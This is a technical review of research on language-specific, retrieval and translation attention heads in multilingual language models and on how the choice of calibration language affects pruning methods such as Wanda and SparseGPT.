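Each figure is an average over five languages. The gain over random gates averaged about 4 points, which is a lot for so few trained numbers. But the researchers kept the language-general heads in the set, so this experiment can't show that the single-language heads produced the gain. The largest gain was in English, where Mistral went from 44.9% to 60.1%, and training random gates accounted for about half of it. The heads may simply help the model find answers in a passage. To separate the two explanations, one could train the gates of the Spanish heads on Greek questions, and vice versa.

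### Masking 384 heads one at a time

Naufil masked single heads in Aya-23-8B and used GPT-3.5-Turbo to mark 500 English and 500 Hindi answers right or wrong for each masked head. He sorted the heads into four groups: English-specific, Hindi-specific, language-agnostic, and those with no effect in either language. The results seem to support Liu and colleagues, but the test was too small to show what a single head does.

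Each of the 500 questions counts for 0.2 percentage points. Switching off a head corrects some answers and spoils others, and the score reflects only the net change. Suppose that 20 answers change. If the head is useless, each change is equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 happens about 4% of the time. For a single head, the score would therefore have to change by at least 10 questions, or 2 points, to be significant. Naufil ran 768 such comparisons, so about 30 useless heads would pass this test by chance. Keeping the risk of even one false alarm below 5% would require a split of 19 to 1, a change of 3.6 points. Few single heads are likely to have such a large effect, especially in the last layers.

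Naufil gives no threshold or error bars and seems to have counted any change as a contribution. Only 12 heads are listed as having no effect in either language, and 31 as affecting English alone. If "no effect" means an identical score, chance could produce both numbers if masking each head flipped two or three English answers and about 13 Hindi answers at random. This doesn't prove that the heads are all alike, because two assumed numbers can easily be made to fit two counts, but the lists are no evidence that they differ.

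His examples show how easily answers change. Asked which substance in a passage about uranium carries the greater risk, the intact model correctly answered "insoluble uranium compounds". Switching off any one of eight different heads changed the answer to "soluble uranium compounds". On a question about a treaty, the intact model was wrong, and switching off any one of five heads corrected it. The competing answers were nearly tied, so a small disturbance was enough to change the result, and these heads probably have no special connection with uranium or treaties.

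The marking adds more noise because the instructions asked GPT-3.5 to judge only whether the answer conveyed the right meaning, so it could accept an English answer to a Hindi question. A head that helps the model keep answering in Hindi could then appear to have no effect. Naufil also used a version of Aya with weights rounded to four bits, while Liu and colleagues ran the model in 16-bit precision, so the two sets of heads are not strictly comparable.

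Measuring the change in loss on the correct answer would be a better use of the same resources, because it reveals effects too small to change the answer.

### Which layers contain the language heads

Liu and colleagues found most of the important heads in the lower layers, while Naufil masked only heads in the upper layers (20 to 32 in his tables). The two studies of Aya therefore hardly overlap, and neither can confirm the other.

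Other results conflict on which layers hold these heads. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) applied LAHIS to two 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2, which was trained mostly on English, and the multilingual Qwen-2.5. In OLMo-2, up to half of the important heads for a language were in the first layer, which agrees with Liu and colleagues. But *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the strongest heads for languages with a large or moderate amount of training data, such as English, Chinese and Hindi, were in layers 12 to 20, while those for languages with little data were in layers 28 to 31. The models differ, and a head's rank also depends on the scoring method.

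Ferrando and Voita found that some heads in the first layers of Llama 2 join the pieces of split words. This may be why heads in the first layers matter so much in a single language. LAHIS might identify many of these word-joining heads.

Further training also changes the lists. Von Rad and colleagues trained both models on factual questions in 12 languages. Standard supervised training replaced between 45% and 75% of the heads on each language's list, and a reinforcement learning method that rewarded consistent answers across languages replaced between 70% and 85%. The overlap between the German and French lists rose from 25% to 90% after the supervised training. Von Rad and colleagues point out that LAHIS is only correlational, so these changes don't show that the heads caused any improvement. But pruning a fine-tuned model with a list made from the original could easily remove the wrong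 heads.

### Script or language

Liu and colleagues tested each language in its usual script, so a head that looks specific to Hindi might instead respond to Devanagari, the script Hindi is normally written in. The results suggest that script isn't the only factor. Spanish, Portuguese, Indonesian and Vietnamese all use the Latin alphabet, as English does, yet removing their top heads from Aya raised perplexity by between 39% and 56%, at least as much as for most languages with their own script. Several Latin-script languages could still share these heads. Liu and colleagues don't discuss the pairs in their heatmap that could be used to check whether languages share heads, such as Spanish and Portuguese (related, same script), Vietnamese and Indonesian (unrelated, same script), and Chinese and Japanese (unrelated, some shared characters).

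Two of the other studies report how much the lists of heads for different languages overlap. Before von Rad and colleagues trained their model further, Japanese and Chinese shared 50% of their heads, German and Indonesian 35%, and German and French 25%. Script and language family don't explain why German shares more heads with Indonesian than with French, since all three use the Latin alphabet and German is related to French but not to Indonesian. The overlap between Japanese and Chinese may reflect their shared characters. All three values are far above the 2% expected by chance for lists of 20 heads, which is probably the length they used. However, the lists may include language-general heads, which would raise the overlap for every pair.

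Kim, Choe and colleagues describe their lists of heads for different languages as almost mutually exclusive. The average Jaccard similarity, the number of shared heads divided by the number on either list, was 0.017 in Llama 3.1 70B and 0.057 in Qwen 2.5 72B. In Llama, only the Korean–Japanese and Chinese–Japanese pairs shared any heads. In Qwen, the highest value was 0.097, for Korean and Chinese, which share neither a script nor a language family. Low overlap is weak evidence of specialisation, because two random lists that each contained 4% of the heads, the share the study started from, would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02. The stronger evidence is that replacing the heads on these lists made correct answers less likely. These heads serve two-step questions in particular, so other language heads might overlap more.

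One language written in two scripts gives a cleaner test. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, used Hindi and Arabic, which people often type in Latin letters. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on the same sentence in both scripts and copied the output of one head at a time from one run into the other. They then measured how far this shifted the model's choice of script for the next token:

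m = log(sum of e^z over native-script tokens) − log(sum of e^z over Latin-script tokens)

Here z is a token's logit, so m is the log odds that the next token starts in the native script. Copying a head's output from the Devanagari run into the Latin run raised m strongly for a few heads in layers 20 to 30 and had no effect for most. In the other direction, many heads had weak effects and none stood out.

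Gurgurov and colleagues then had the model answer 70 new Hindi prompts written in Latin letters. Copying the outputs of the top five heads at every step made it answer in Devanagari every time. Copying them only for the first token worked on 36% of the prompts. Copying the top three, five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads never worked. Gurgurov and colleagues describe the group as redundant, but the results look more like a threshold, since no smaller set they tried worked reliably. The same five heads also switched the model's answers to Devanagari prompts into Latin letters in 77% of cases.

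These heads are not tied to one language. The top heads for Hindi and for Arabic were largely the same, and copying their outputs also changed the script in most of the other languages tested (Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese, with ten questions each). Largely the same heads therefore carry the information across these languages, but a head may still write something different in each one, because the copied outputs came from the same question in the target language's own script.

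With the top ten heads set to zero, the model still answered 80% of Devanagari prompts in Devanagari, but it switched to Latin letters for the other 20%. Pruning these heads would therefore do less damage than the copying experiment suggests. An English test would miss that damage, because setting the heads to zero never changed the script of answers to Latin-letter prompts.

The script heads are in the upper half of the model, while LAHIS mostly selects heads in the lower layers, so the two groups probably overlap little. But script can also affect the lower layers, where a model processes its input. The Llama 3 tokenizer splits Devanagari characters into smaller pieces. LAHIS would label a head that joins those pieces a Hindi head, even though it would matter much less for Hindi written in Latin letters.

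Experiments on units smaller than heads, such as neurons and features, give mixed results. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) compared the neurons tied to a language in its own script with those tied to the same sentences in Latin letters. The overlap was low in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, which suggests that the neurons respond largely to script. But software produced the Latin versions, and the models may rarely have seen text spelled that way. Serbian avoids this problem because its speakers use both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and the two convert almost letter for letter. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) used 90 short Serbian sentences, and Gurgurov and colleagues cite it as evidence that the same sentence activates largely overlapping features in both scripts.

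Serbian would also suit a test of language heads, because it is written in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. One could compute LAHIS on the same Serbian text in each script, and on translations into Russian (a related language in Cyrillic) and Croatian (a nearly identical language in Latin letters). If the heads for Cyrillic Serbian matched those for Latin Serbian and Croatian, they would follow the language, but if they matched the Russian heads instead, script would be the better explanation. The test should again sum the loss over each sentence, and it should switch off the top heads for each version and measure the effect on all four.

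## Heads that retrieve and translate across languages

Liu and colleagues' LAHIS score identifies the heads that matter for a given language. Other researchers start from a function, such as finding a fact in a long document or translating a sentence, and have found that, to a large extent, the same heads perform it in every language. But an English test can still miss such a head if the model uses it mainly when reading one language and writing another.

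### The needle-in-a-haystack test

In this test, researchers hide one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask the model a question that only this sentence answers. One needle is the claim that the best thing to do in Beijing is to walk in Chaoyang Park and drink an espresso in the evening. The model can't have learned this in training, so a correct answer must come from the context.

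A retrieval head copies the needle into the answer. To find such heads, researchers check which position each head attends to most as the model writes each token. They count a hit if that position is inside the needle and holds the token being written, as when the model writes "Park" and the head attends most to "Park" in the needle.

retrieval score = number of hits / number of tokens in the needle

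The score is an average over many tests with different haystack lengths and needle positions. The cut-off score for a retrieval head varies. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, used 0.1 for Llama 3.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3, after trying several values.

### Retrieval heads in five languages

In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues ran the test 600 times each in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans. They took the haystacks from each language's Wikipedia and translated three English needles with Google Translate. Their cut-off of 0.01 was very low, since with a 25-token needle a head passes if it copies, on average, one token every four tests.

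| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-3.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Retrieval heads in at least one language | 203 | 183 | 212 |
| In all five languages | 117 (57.6%) | 84 (45.9%) | 88 (41.5%) |
| In two to four languages | 59 (29.1%) | 77 (42.1%) | 69 (32.5%) |
| In one language only | 27 (13.3%) | 22 (12.0%) | 55 (25.9%) |

If the five lists were unrelated, fewer than one Qwen head would appear on all of them. The percentages also understate the sharing for any one language. Qwen has about 160 retrieval heads per language, so the 117 shared heads make up 73% of a typical list.

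English accounts for 43 of Phi's 55 single-language heads, but only 10 of Qwen's 27 and 13 of Llama's 22. A search in English alone would therefore miss at least 12 retrieval heads in Phi, 17 in Qwen and 9 in Llama, plus any that only the other languages share.

Patel and colleagues suggest that models share more retrieval heads across languages when they are trained on more non-English text. By their estimates, Qwen was trained on at least 7 trillion non-English tokens, Llama on about 750 billion and Phi on about 340 billion, and the models rank in the same order by how many heads they share. The ranking fits only the absolute amount of non-English text, because non-English text made up a larger proportion of Phi's training data than of Llama's (10% against 5%). The comparison can't settle the question, since it covers only three models that differ in many other ways. The result also depends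 on the number of languages tested. When the researchers tested Qwen on seven languages, the fraction of shared heads fell and the fraction serving a single language rose.

The test may exaggerate how different Swahili is. The model writes at most 50 tokens, and one of the Swahili needles has 29 words. At two tokens per word, it would need 58 tokens, so the end of the needle would not be scored and every head would score a little too low. The translations also have flaws. One English needle has "dive a car" instead of "drive a car". Google Translate corrected this typo in German and Chinese but translated it literally in Swahili and Afrikaans. A head can copy nonsense as well as sense, so this probably matters less than the token limit.

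### Evidence in one language, answer in another

A head that copies tokens helps little when the needle is in English and the answer must be in German. Patel and colleagues therefore looked for retrieval-transition heads, which link the evidence in one language to the answer in another. The score works like the retrieval score, except that a hit requires the head to attend most to a needle token that the output token translates. For example, when the model outputs "Abend", the head should attend most to "evening". The needle was in Chinese when the answer was in English, and in English for all other answer languages.

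Qwen3-30B, a language model, labeled which tokens translate each other. About a third of its links were wrong when checked against a human annotator's on 50 English–Chinese examples, often because it linked the answering model's own comments to the needle. Replacing it with GPT-4.1 gave the same top 15 heads for English and 13 of the same 15 for Chinese. The ranking is therefore stable across these two models, although they may make the same mistakes.

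In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 transition heads shared only two heads in English, German and Swahili, six in Chinese and none in Afrikaans. The top 100 of each shared 57 to 71, compared with about 13 expected by chance. So the two groups overlap a lot, but their strongest heads mostly differ. The strongest transition heads were in the middle layers (14 to 23), while many of the strongest retrieval heads were in the last three layers. The rankings of transition heads for different answer languages correlated strongly, so these heads also seem to serve many languages.

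### Removing retrieval and transition heads

Patel and colleagues then switched off 25 heads at a time and tested the models on four benchmarks. MMLU-ProX has difficult multiple-choice questions, MGSM has school mathematics problems, and MLQA and XQuAD have questions whose answers are in a passage. Each test used a single language for the question, context and answer. The table gives the average accuracy or F1 score over three to five languages.

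| Model and benchmark | All heads | 25 random heads off | 25 retrieval heads off | 25 transition heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-ProX | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MGSM | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MLQA | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, XQuAD | 10.3 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-ProX | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MGSM | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
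| Llama 3.1 8B, MLQA | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XQuAD | 31.7 | 33.3 | 26.4 | 24.7 |

On average, turning off the transition heads always did more harm than turning off the retrieval heads. But in 6 of the 30 single-language comparisons, the retrieval heads mattered more, including German on both passage tests in Llama. The averages also include some weak tests. For example, Qwen's F1 score on Chinese XQuAD was only 0.8 with all heads on, so turning heads off could barely lower it.

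The researchers again used a language model as judge to sort Qwen's new mistakes by type. On the German MMLU-ProX questions that Qwen newly got wrong both without its retrieval heads and without its transition heads, 13% of the answers were incoherent in the first case and 64% in the second. In English the figures were 10% and 31%. A model without its transition heads more often falls into repetition or nonsense, while a model without its retrieval heads usually writes fluently but gets the facts wrong.

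The removal method, as Patel and colleagues describe it, would not fully remove a head's output. Before the softmax, they replace all of the head's attention scores with the same large negative number, which they expect to bring its weights close to zero. But softmax turns equal scores into equal weights, however negative the scores are, so the head would average over all the positions it can attend to and keep adding that average to the running vector. Ma and Okazaki avoid this by setting the head's part of the output matrix to zero. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, some of the damage may come from the averages. Patel and colleagues also didn't match the random heads to the transition heads by layer.

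### What the English results mean

Removing Llama's transition heads lowered its accuracy on English mathematics from 73.2% to 3.6%, so testing the pruned model in English would reveal the damage. But ranking heads by how well they copy English text can miss transition heads. In Qwen, the top 15 retrieval heads by this measure include only 2 of the top 15 transition heads. Patel and colleagues warn that some memory-saving methods use this kind of score to decide which heads' keys and values to keep.

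The English collapse also makes it doubtful that these heads are used only to move between languages. They may find information by meaning, which a model also needs when it paraphrases an English document in English. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, point out that scores based on literal copying miss such heads by construction. An English-only test with a paraphrased answer might therefore find many of the transition heads.

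### Token alignment heads

A second group of heads does for translation what retrieval heads do for copying. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, who are not the researchers behind LAHIS, looked for heads that link each word of a translation to its source word. They report finding them in every large language model they studied. Paper Notes' *Token Alignment Heads*, a third-party summary of the study, describes the procedure:

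1. GPT-4o matches the tokens of translated sentences with the source tokens they translate. The researchers keep only matches with a confidence above 0.9.
2. The model under study translates the sentences. For each token it writes, the researchers check whether a head's largest weight falls on the matching source token.
3. They divide the hits by the number of output tokens that have a match, and average over sentences.

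translation score = number of hits / number of output tokens with a match

A head counts as a token alignment head if its score is above 0.1. According to Paper Notes, fewer than 8% of heads in each model met this threshold, and only about 3% did in Mistral-7B. They were concentrated in the middle layers. Transition heads are defined similarly and also lie in the middle layers, and between 3% and 8% of Qwen's heads had a transition score above 0.1. The two groups probably overlap. Both studies used Llama 3.1 8B, so comparing their lists of heads for that model would show how much.

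The alignment heads were largely the same across language pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 heads for two pairs usually had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, meaning they shared at least 18 heads. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' result for a dedicated translation model, but here the same heads also served different target languages.

Removing the alignment heads lowered BLEU by more than 17 points in the worst case, while removing random heads outside the group had almost no effect. Without its top 30 alignment heads, Llama 3.1 8B copied the English sentence word for word instead of translating it. It could still copy, so the removal damaged something more specific than its ability to use the context.

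Removing these heads lowered scores on multilingual versions of two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and ARC, by up to about 10 points. It had little effect on XNLI and on XCOPA, a test of cause and effect, and often less than removing random heads did. A researcher who checked a pruned model only on XNLI, even in many languages, could miss that it could no longer translate.

Liu, Han and colleagues also used the heads to find training text that depends on them. They scored each text by how much the loss rose when the top 20 alignment heads were turned off, then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with different amounts of the highest-scoring 1.3% of the multilingual data. Translation quality, measured by chrF++ (a score based on matching characters and words), was 43.9 with the ordinary mix, 41.3 without the selected texts, and 46.7 when they appeared three times as often. Scores on a multilingual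 story-completion test barely changed, staying between 58.2 and 58.4. Heads that matter little for most text can therefore depend on a small part of the training data.

The simultaneous translation system in *AlignAtt4LLM* (2026) uses the translation score to select eight heads per language pair in a Gemma model, then uses their attention to decide when it has received enough speech to continue translating. The selected heads were late in the network, so such heads are not always in the middle layers.

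### Different methods find different translation heads

Researchers who looked for translation heads by their effect on the output also found a small, shared group, though not always the same heads. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, studied translation between English and ten other languages. They gave the models example translations and spoiled the examples in one of two ways. In one version, the translations were correct but in the wrong languages. In the other, they were in the right language but had unrelated meanings. The researchers then replaced one head's output with its average from runs with intact examples and measured how much the correct next token recovered:

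recovery = log p(correct token, head replaced) − log p(correct token)

The first version identifies "language heads", which help the model choose the output language, and the second "translation heads", which help it preserve the meaning. In each case, 5 to 10 heads stood out, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. The two groups hardly overlapped. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar division for Chinese and English, with some heads attending to the source words and others to cues such as the name of a language or a colon.

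Lasnier and colleagues also compared these heads' outputs across language pairs. In Gemma-3-12B, the top translation head's output was similar across pairs (a cosine similarity of 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means the same direction), while the top language head's output was similar mainly when the target language was the same. The same few heads can therefore carry the instruction to write in French or in Swahili.

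None of these heads matched the alignment heads that Liu, Han and colleagues had found in the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the different aims of the two searches, but the averaging probably also plays a part. An alignment head passes on a different word each time, and its average output over many sentences doesn't preserve any of those words, so replacing its output with the average can't restore the translation. A head that signals "translate now" gives much the same output every time, so the average keeps its signal.

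Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, tested 56 directions among eight languages in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya-23-8B. They compared how likely a model finds a correct translation after reading the right source sentence and after reading a different one:

M = log p(translation | right sentence) − log p(translation | wrong sentence)

They then estimated each head's contribution to M from gradients. Several heads ranked in the top 20 for all 56 translation directions, and nearly all the leading heads pushed M the same way in virtually every direction. As a control, they had the models copy a sentence in the same language instead of translating it, and the leading heads mattered several times less. They measured the heads only at the last position of the prompt, before the model starts writing, so their lists could be missing heads that align each later word.

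Their removal experiment suggests that these heads are not purely bilingual. They replaced the outputs of the ten most helpful heads for each target language with averages. BLEU fell in all eight languages, by roughly twice as much as when they replaced random heads from the same layers. Replacing the random heads therefore also did substantial damage to translation, unlike in the experiment by Liu, Han and colleagues. Replacing the helpful heads also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers on GlobalMMLU, a knowledge test in a single language, again by more than replacing random heads did. The effect on a grammar test was smaller.

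### How an English test misses a shared head

The mixture formula for head importance applies to tasks as well as languages. For example, one hypothetical head might help a little everywhere, while another only links words across languages.

| Head | Rise in loss per token, English text | Rise in loss per token, Swahili text | Rise in loss per token, English–Swahili translation |
|---|---|---|---|
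| General head | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Alignment head | 0 | 0 | 0.400 |

The alignment head scores zero on English text and is removed first. Adding Swahili text doesn't help, even in equal share, because each text contains only one language. The head scores higher than the general head only when translations make up more than 3% of the tokens. It would look useless in every language tested, although translating any of them requires it.

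Real heads are less clear-cut than the invented one, because removing them also harmed performance on single-language knowledge tests and, for the transition heads, on English mathematics. But the small effect on XNLI and the weak effects in the copying control suggest that many of them matter much less when only one language is present. A scoring corpus for a model that will translate should therefore contain some translation, not just text in several languages.

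The effect of removing language heads depends on the direction of translation. When Lasnier and colleagues removed 1% of the language heads from Gemma-3-12B, the model could no longer write in the target language when translating from English, and often mixed several languages in one sentence. It still wrote English when translating into English. The researchers think English is the model's default, so it needs these heads mainly to write in other languages. A test with English output would therefore miss this failure.

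The heads are largely the same across language pairs, so a corpus probably doesn't need every pair. Ten languages give 90 translation directions, but a few from English into very different languages might be enough. Languages with little training text may need their own check. In Gemma-3-12B, the outputs of the leading heads for Wolof, a West African language, were the least similar to those for other languages. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the model's poor command of Wolof.

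## Choosing the calibration language when compressing a multilingual model

Engineers who compress a large language model rarely rank its attention heads to decide what to remove. The common methods remove single weights, whole layers or, in mixture-of-experts models, whole experts. Like head pruning, these methods need sample text to choose what to remove, and this calibration text has usually been English. When researchers calibrated on other languages, perplexity in those languages often fell a lot, but scores on reading and knowledge tests improved much less. None of these studies removed individual heads, so they give only indirect evidence about heads, from removing some of a head's weights or the whole layer that contains it.

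### How Wanda scores a weight

Each number in a layer's output is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights:

output = W₁·x₁ + W₂·x₂ + …

The simplest way to prune is to remove the smallest weights. But a small weight on a large input can contribute more than a large weight on a small input, and inputs differ enormously in size. In models above about 6 billion parameters, a few inputs are roughly 100 times larger than the rest, and setting them to zero ruins the model. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the two sizes:

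score of weight Wᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

Wᵢⱼ connects input j to output i. ‖Xⱼ‖ is the size of input j over the calibration corpus, computed by squaring its value at every token, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The method, called Wanda, works through the model from the first layer to the last:

1. Run the calibration corpus through the layer and record the size of each input.
2. Compute the scores and sort the weights that feed each output.
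3. For each output, set the lowest-scoring half to zero (or whatever share is to be removed).
4. Run the corpus through the pruned layer, so that the next layer gets the inputs it will have in the finished model.

Wanda removes weights without retraining the model or changing the weights that remain. Sun and colleagues calibrated it on 128 sequences from the C4 web corpus. Removing half the weights lowered Llama 2-70B's average accuracy on seven English tasks from 67.1% to 67.0%, and Llama 2-7B's from 59.7% to 56.2%. Removing the smallest weights instead lowered accuracy to 60.9% and 51.1%, respectively.

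The calibration language enters the score through the input sizes, as two invented weights that feed the same output show.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weight | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Typical size of its input, English text | 2 | 3 |
| Typical size of its input, Hindi text | 2 | 8 |
| Score with English calibration | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Score with Hindi calibration | 1.0 | 1.6 |

English calibration removes weight 2, and Hindi calibration removes weight 1. Because Wanda adds up squares, the squared scores follow the mixture formula for head importance:

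score² on a mixed corpus = w₁·(score in language 1)² + w₂·(score in language 2)²

In a mixture of English and Hindi, weight 2 survives once Hindi makes up 29% of the tokens. With a plain average instead of Wanda's squaring, the threshold would be 40%, so Wanda protects rare languages slightly better. But if the corpus contains equal shares of seven languages and the other six behave like English, Hindi makes up only 14% of the tokens, and Wanda still prunes weight 2.

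Unlike the head scores, Wanda measures how large an input is and never computes the loss, so a weight can score high on Hindi text without helping to predict Hindi.

### Perplexity with seven calibration languages

Kurz and colleagues found in a 2024 preprint that calibrating on a language generally gives the lowest perplexity in that language. Kurz, Chen and colleagues published a journal version in January 2026, retitled *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, with new measurements. In both versions, they prune half the weights of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Aya 23 (8 and 35 billion), calibrating on web text in Arabic, German, English, Spanish, Russian, Swahili or Chinese. Swahili is the only one of these languages that neither model's developers report training on.

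The preprint used 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens per language. For the 8B models, the published version uses 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That is half as much text, although the paper gives the total as a million tokens. The larger models still use the original 128 sequences.

Kurz and colleagues tested both Wanda and SparseGPT, an earlier method that also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the removed ones. The table gives the published perplexities for Llama 3 8B, averaged over five pruning runs.

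| Test language | Not pruned | Wanda, English calibration | Wanda, same language | SparseGPT, English calibration | SparseGPT, same language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.2 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
| German | 10.7 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 17.0 | 13.6 |
| Spanish | 12.9 | 21.3 | 19.2 | 19.8 | 16.4 |
| Russian | 9.2 | 18.3 | 15.0 | 16.0 | 11.8 |
| Arabic | 13.7 | 44.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 | 19.1 |
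| Chinese | 14.2 | 35.6 | 31.6 | 32.4 | 22.3 |
| Swahili | 11.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 | 33.6 | 16.1 |

Pruning with Wanda calibrated on English text multiplies perplexity by 1.6 in English, 3.2 in Arabic and 3.6 in Swahili. Testing in English alone would show only the smallest of these increases. Calibrating on Arabic lowers the Arabic factor to 2.2, still well above the English one. The choice of calibration text therefore explains only part of the extra damage in Arabic. The rest may come from Llama having fewer redundant weights for Arabic.

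SparseGPT gains more from matching the language, and Swahili perplexity falls by half. Part of this gain probably comes from SparseGPT fitting the remaining weights to the calibration text, which adapts the model slightly to Swahili, rather than from choosing better weights to remove. Wanda's gain is a cleaner measure of the effect of selection alone.

In the published tables for both 8B models, calibrating on a language gives the lowest perplexity in that language, for every language tested. The preprint had a few exceptions. For instance, with Wanda on Llama, Chinese perplexity was 23.6 after Russian calibration and 24.4 after Chinese calibration. The preprint averaged only three runs, so such small differences may have been noise.

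### Reading and knowledge tests

Task performance improved less than the lower perplexity might suggest. Kurz and colleagues tested the pruned models on multiple-choice questions and on closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. Calibrating on the test language gave the best of the seven results in 58.3% of comparisons for Llama 3 8B and 45.8% for Aya 23 8B, compared with about 14% expected by chance. In pairwise comparisons with the other calibration languages, it gave the better result 66.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Matching the language therefore helps, but the differences are small and the confidence intervals usually overlap.

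Calibrating on the test language gave Aya no advantage over calibrating on English in Belebele, a reading test with the same passages in every language. Average accuracy over the five test languages other than English was 79.7% before pruning. After pruning with Wanda, it was 68.4% with English calibration and 68.3% with calibration on the test language. Calibrating on Swahili, in which the model is weak, lowered it by about three more points, to 65.3%. With English calibration, accuracy fell by 8.8 points in English and by an average of 11.3 points in the other languages, a much smaller gap than Llama's perplexities would suggest.

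Llama's scores on the same test are hard to interpret. Before pruning, Llama 3 8B got 42.1% on English Belebele and 31.4% on English MMLU, a test of school and university subjects. After Wanda removed half its weights, it got 69.5% and 40.9%. Pruning can't have added knowledge, so these scores probably depend partly on something else, such as whether the model gives its answer in the expected form. On the other two multiple-choice tests, scores fell after pruning in every language, as expected. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on these two tests over all test languages after pruning with SparseGPT.

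| Test | Not pruned | English calibration | Test language | Mix of all seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science questions) | 38.0% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 32.2% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 43.9% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 40.2% |

The mix contained 512 sequences, with only a seventh of the text in each language, but calibrating on it worked almost as well as calibrating separately for each language. This is the most useful result here for someone who needs one pruned model for many languages. However, Kurz and colleagues found no pattern to which pairs of languages worked well together, and closely related languages were not reliably better substitutes for each other than distant ones.

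Scores fell most on closed-book questions. Wanda lowered Llama's F1 score on German questions from 27.0 to 6.0 with German calibration and to 5.4 with English calibration. On English questions, the score fell from 38.6 to 20.4. German lost more than three quarters of its score and English about half, and the calibration language made little difference to these losses.

To explain why perplexity and task scores diverge, Kurz and colleagues averaged each layer's outputs for each language and found the directions in which these averages differ. They treated the part of an output along those directions as language-specific and the rest as language-agnostic. Calibrating on the test language reduced the damage to the language-specific part, mainly in the first and last layers. The language-agnostic part changed by about the same amount whatever the calibration language. They suggest that knowledge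 and reasoning lie in the language-agnostic part. This fits the test scores, but that part contains everything that doesn't distinguish one language's average from another's, and the researchers didn't intervene on it to see which abilities depend on it.

The calibration language mattered less in the larger models. On German HellaSwag, Llama 3 70B scored 45.7% before pruning and 45.8% after Wanda with either English or German calibration. Swahili may be an exception. On Swahili Belebele, Llama 3 70B scored 67.3% after SparseGPT with Swahili calibration and 61.1% with English, although Aya 23 35B did slightly better with English calibration (40.2% against 38.8%).

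### How weight pruning can remove a head

Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output, and in the matrix that computes the queries, each output belongs to one head. So if Wanda removes half the weights, every head loses exactly half of its query weights, whatever the calibration language.

The matrix that carries the heads' outputs back into the running vector takes input from every head in the layer, so pruning compares weights from different heads with each other. A head that adds little on English text supplies small inputs to this matrix, and its weights score low. With English calibration, a head active only in Thai could lose most of its output weights, which would nearly remove the head. This is the most direct way the calibration language could affect heads in weight pruning.

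The published study by Kurz and colleagues contains some indirect evidence. They compared which weights SparseGPT removed from Llama 3 8B after calibration on German, English and Chinese, measuring overlap as the number of weights removed in both cases divided by the number removed in either. In the first layer, the removed query, key and value weights overlapped by more than 0.95, whereas two random halves would overlap by 0.33. The removed output weights of the attention blocks overlapped less, especially in the early and late layers. After layer 20, which output weights were removed also varied between samples of the same language, so some of the difference there is noise.

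The comparison doesn't show whether the differences are concentrated in a few heads or spread evenly over all of them. SparseGPT also groups weights differently from Wanda, so its lists can't be used to determine what Wanda does. Adding up the output weights that Wanda removes from each head, for each calibration language, would answer the question without running the model again.

### M-Wanda

Choenni and Titov calibrated Wanda on 15 languages, using 16 sequences in English and 8 in each other language, and made three changes to the method itself.

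The first change decides how much to remove from each layer. Wanda takes the same share everywhere, while M-Wanda removes less from layers whose inputs look similar across languages:

layer score = average correlation between languages × sum of the correlations within each language

The correlations compare average input activations. The second factor lowers the score of layers whose activations are unstable even within one language. For most models, the researchers let each layer's share of removed weights differ from the overall share by at most 4 points, so at 50% overall, each layer loses 46% to 54% of its weights. In Llama and Aya, the lower layers and the last few keep the most weights.

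The other two changes alter the score of each weight:

score = |W| · (‖X‖ + λ · bonus) · share of tokens on which the input is active

The bonus raises the score of inputs whose activity differs between languages, and λ sets the size of the bonus. The last factor lowers the score of inputs that vary a lot between languages but are almost never active, since these differences may be noise.

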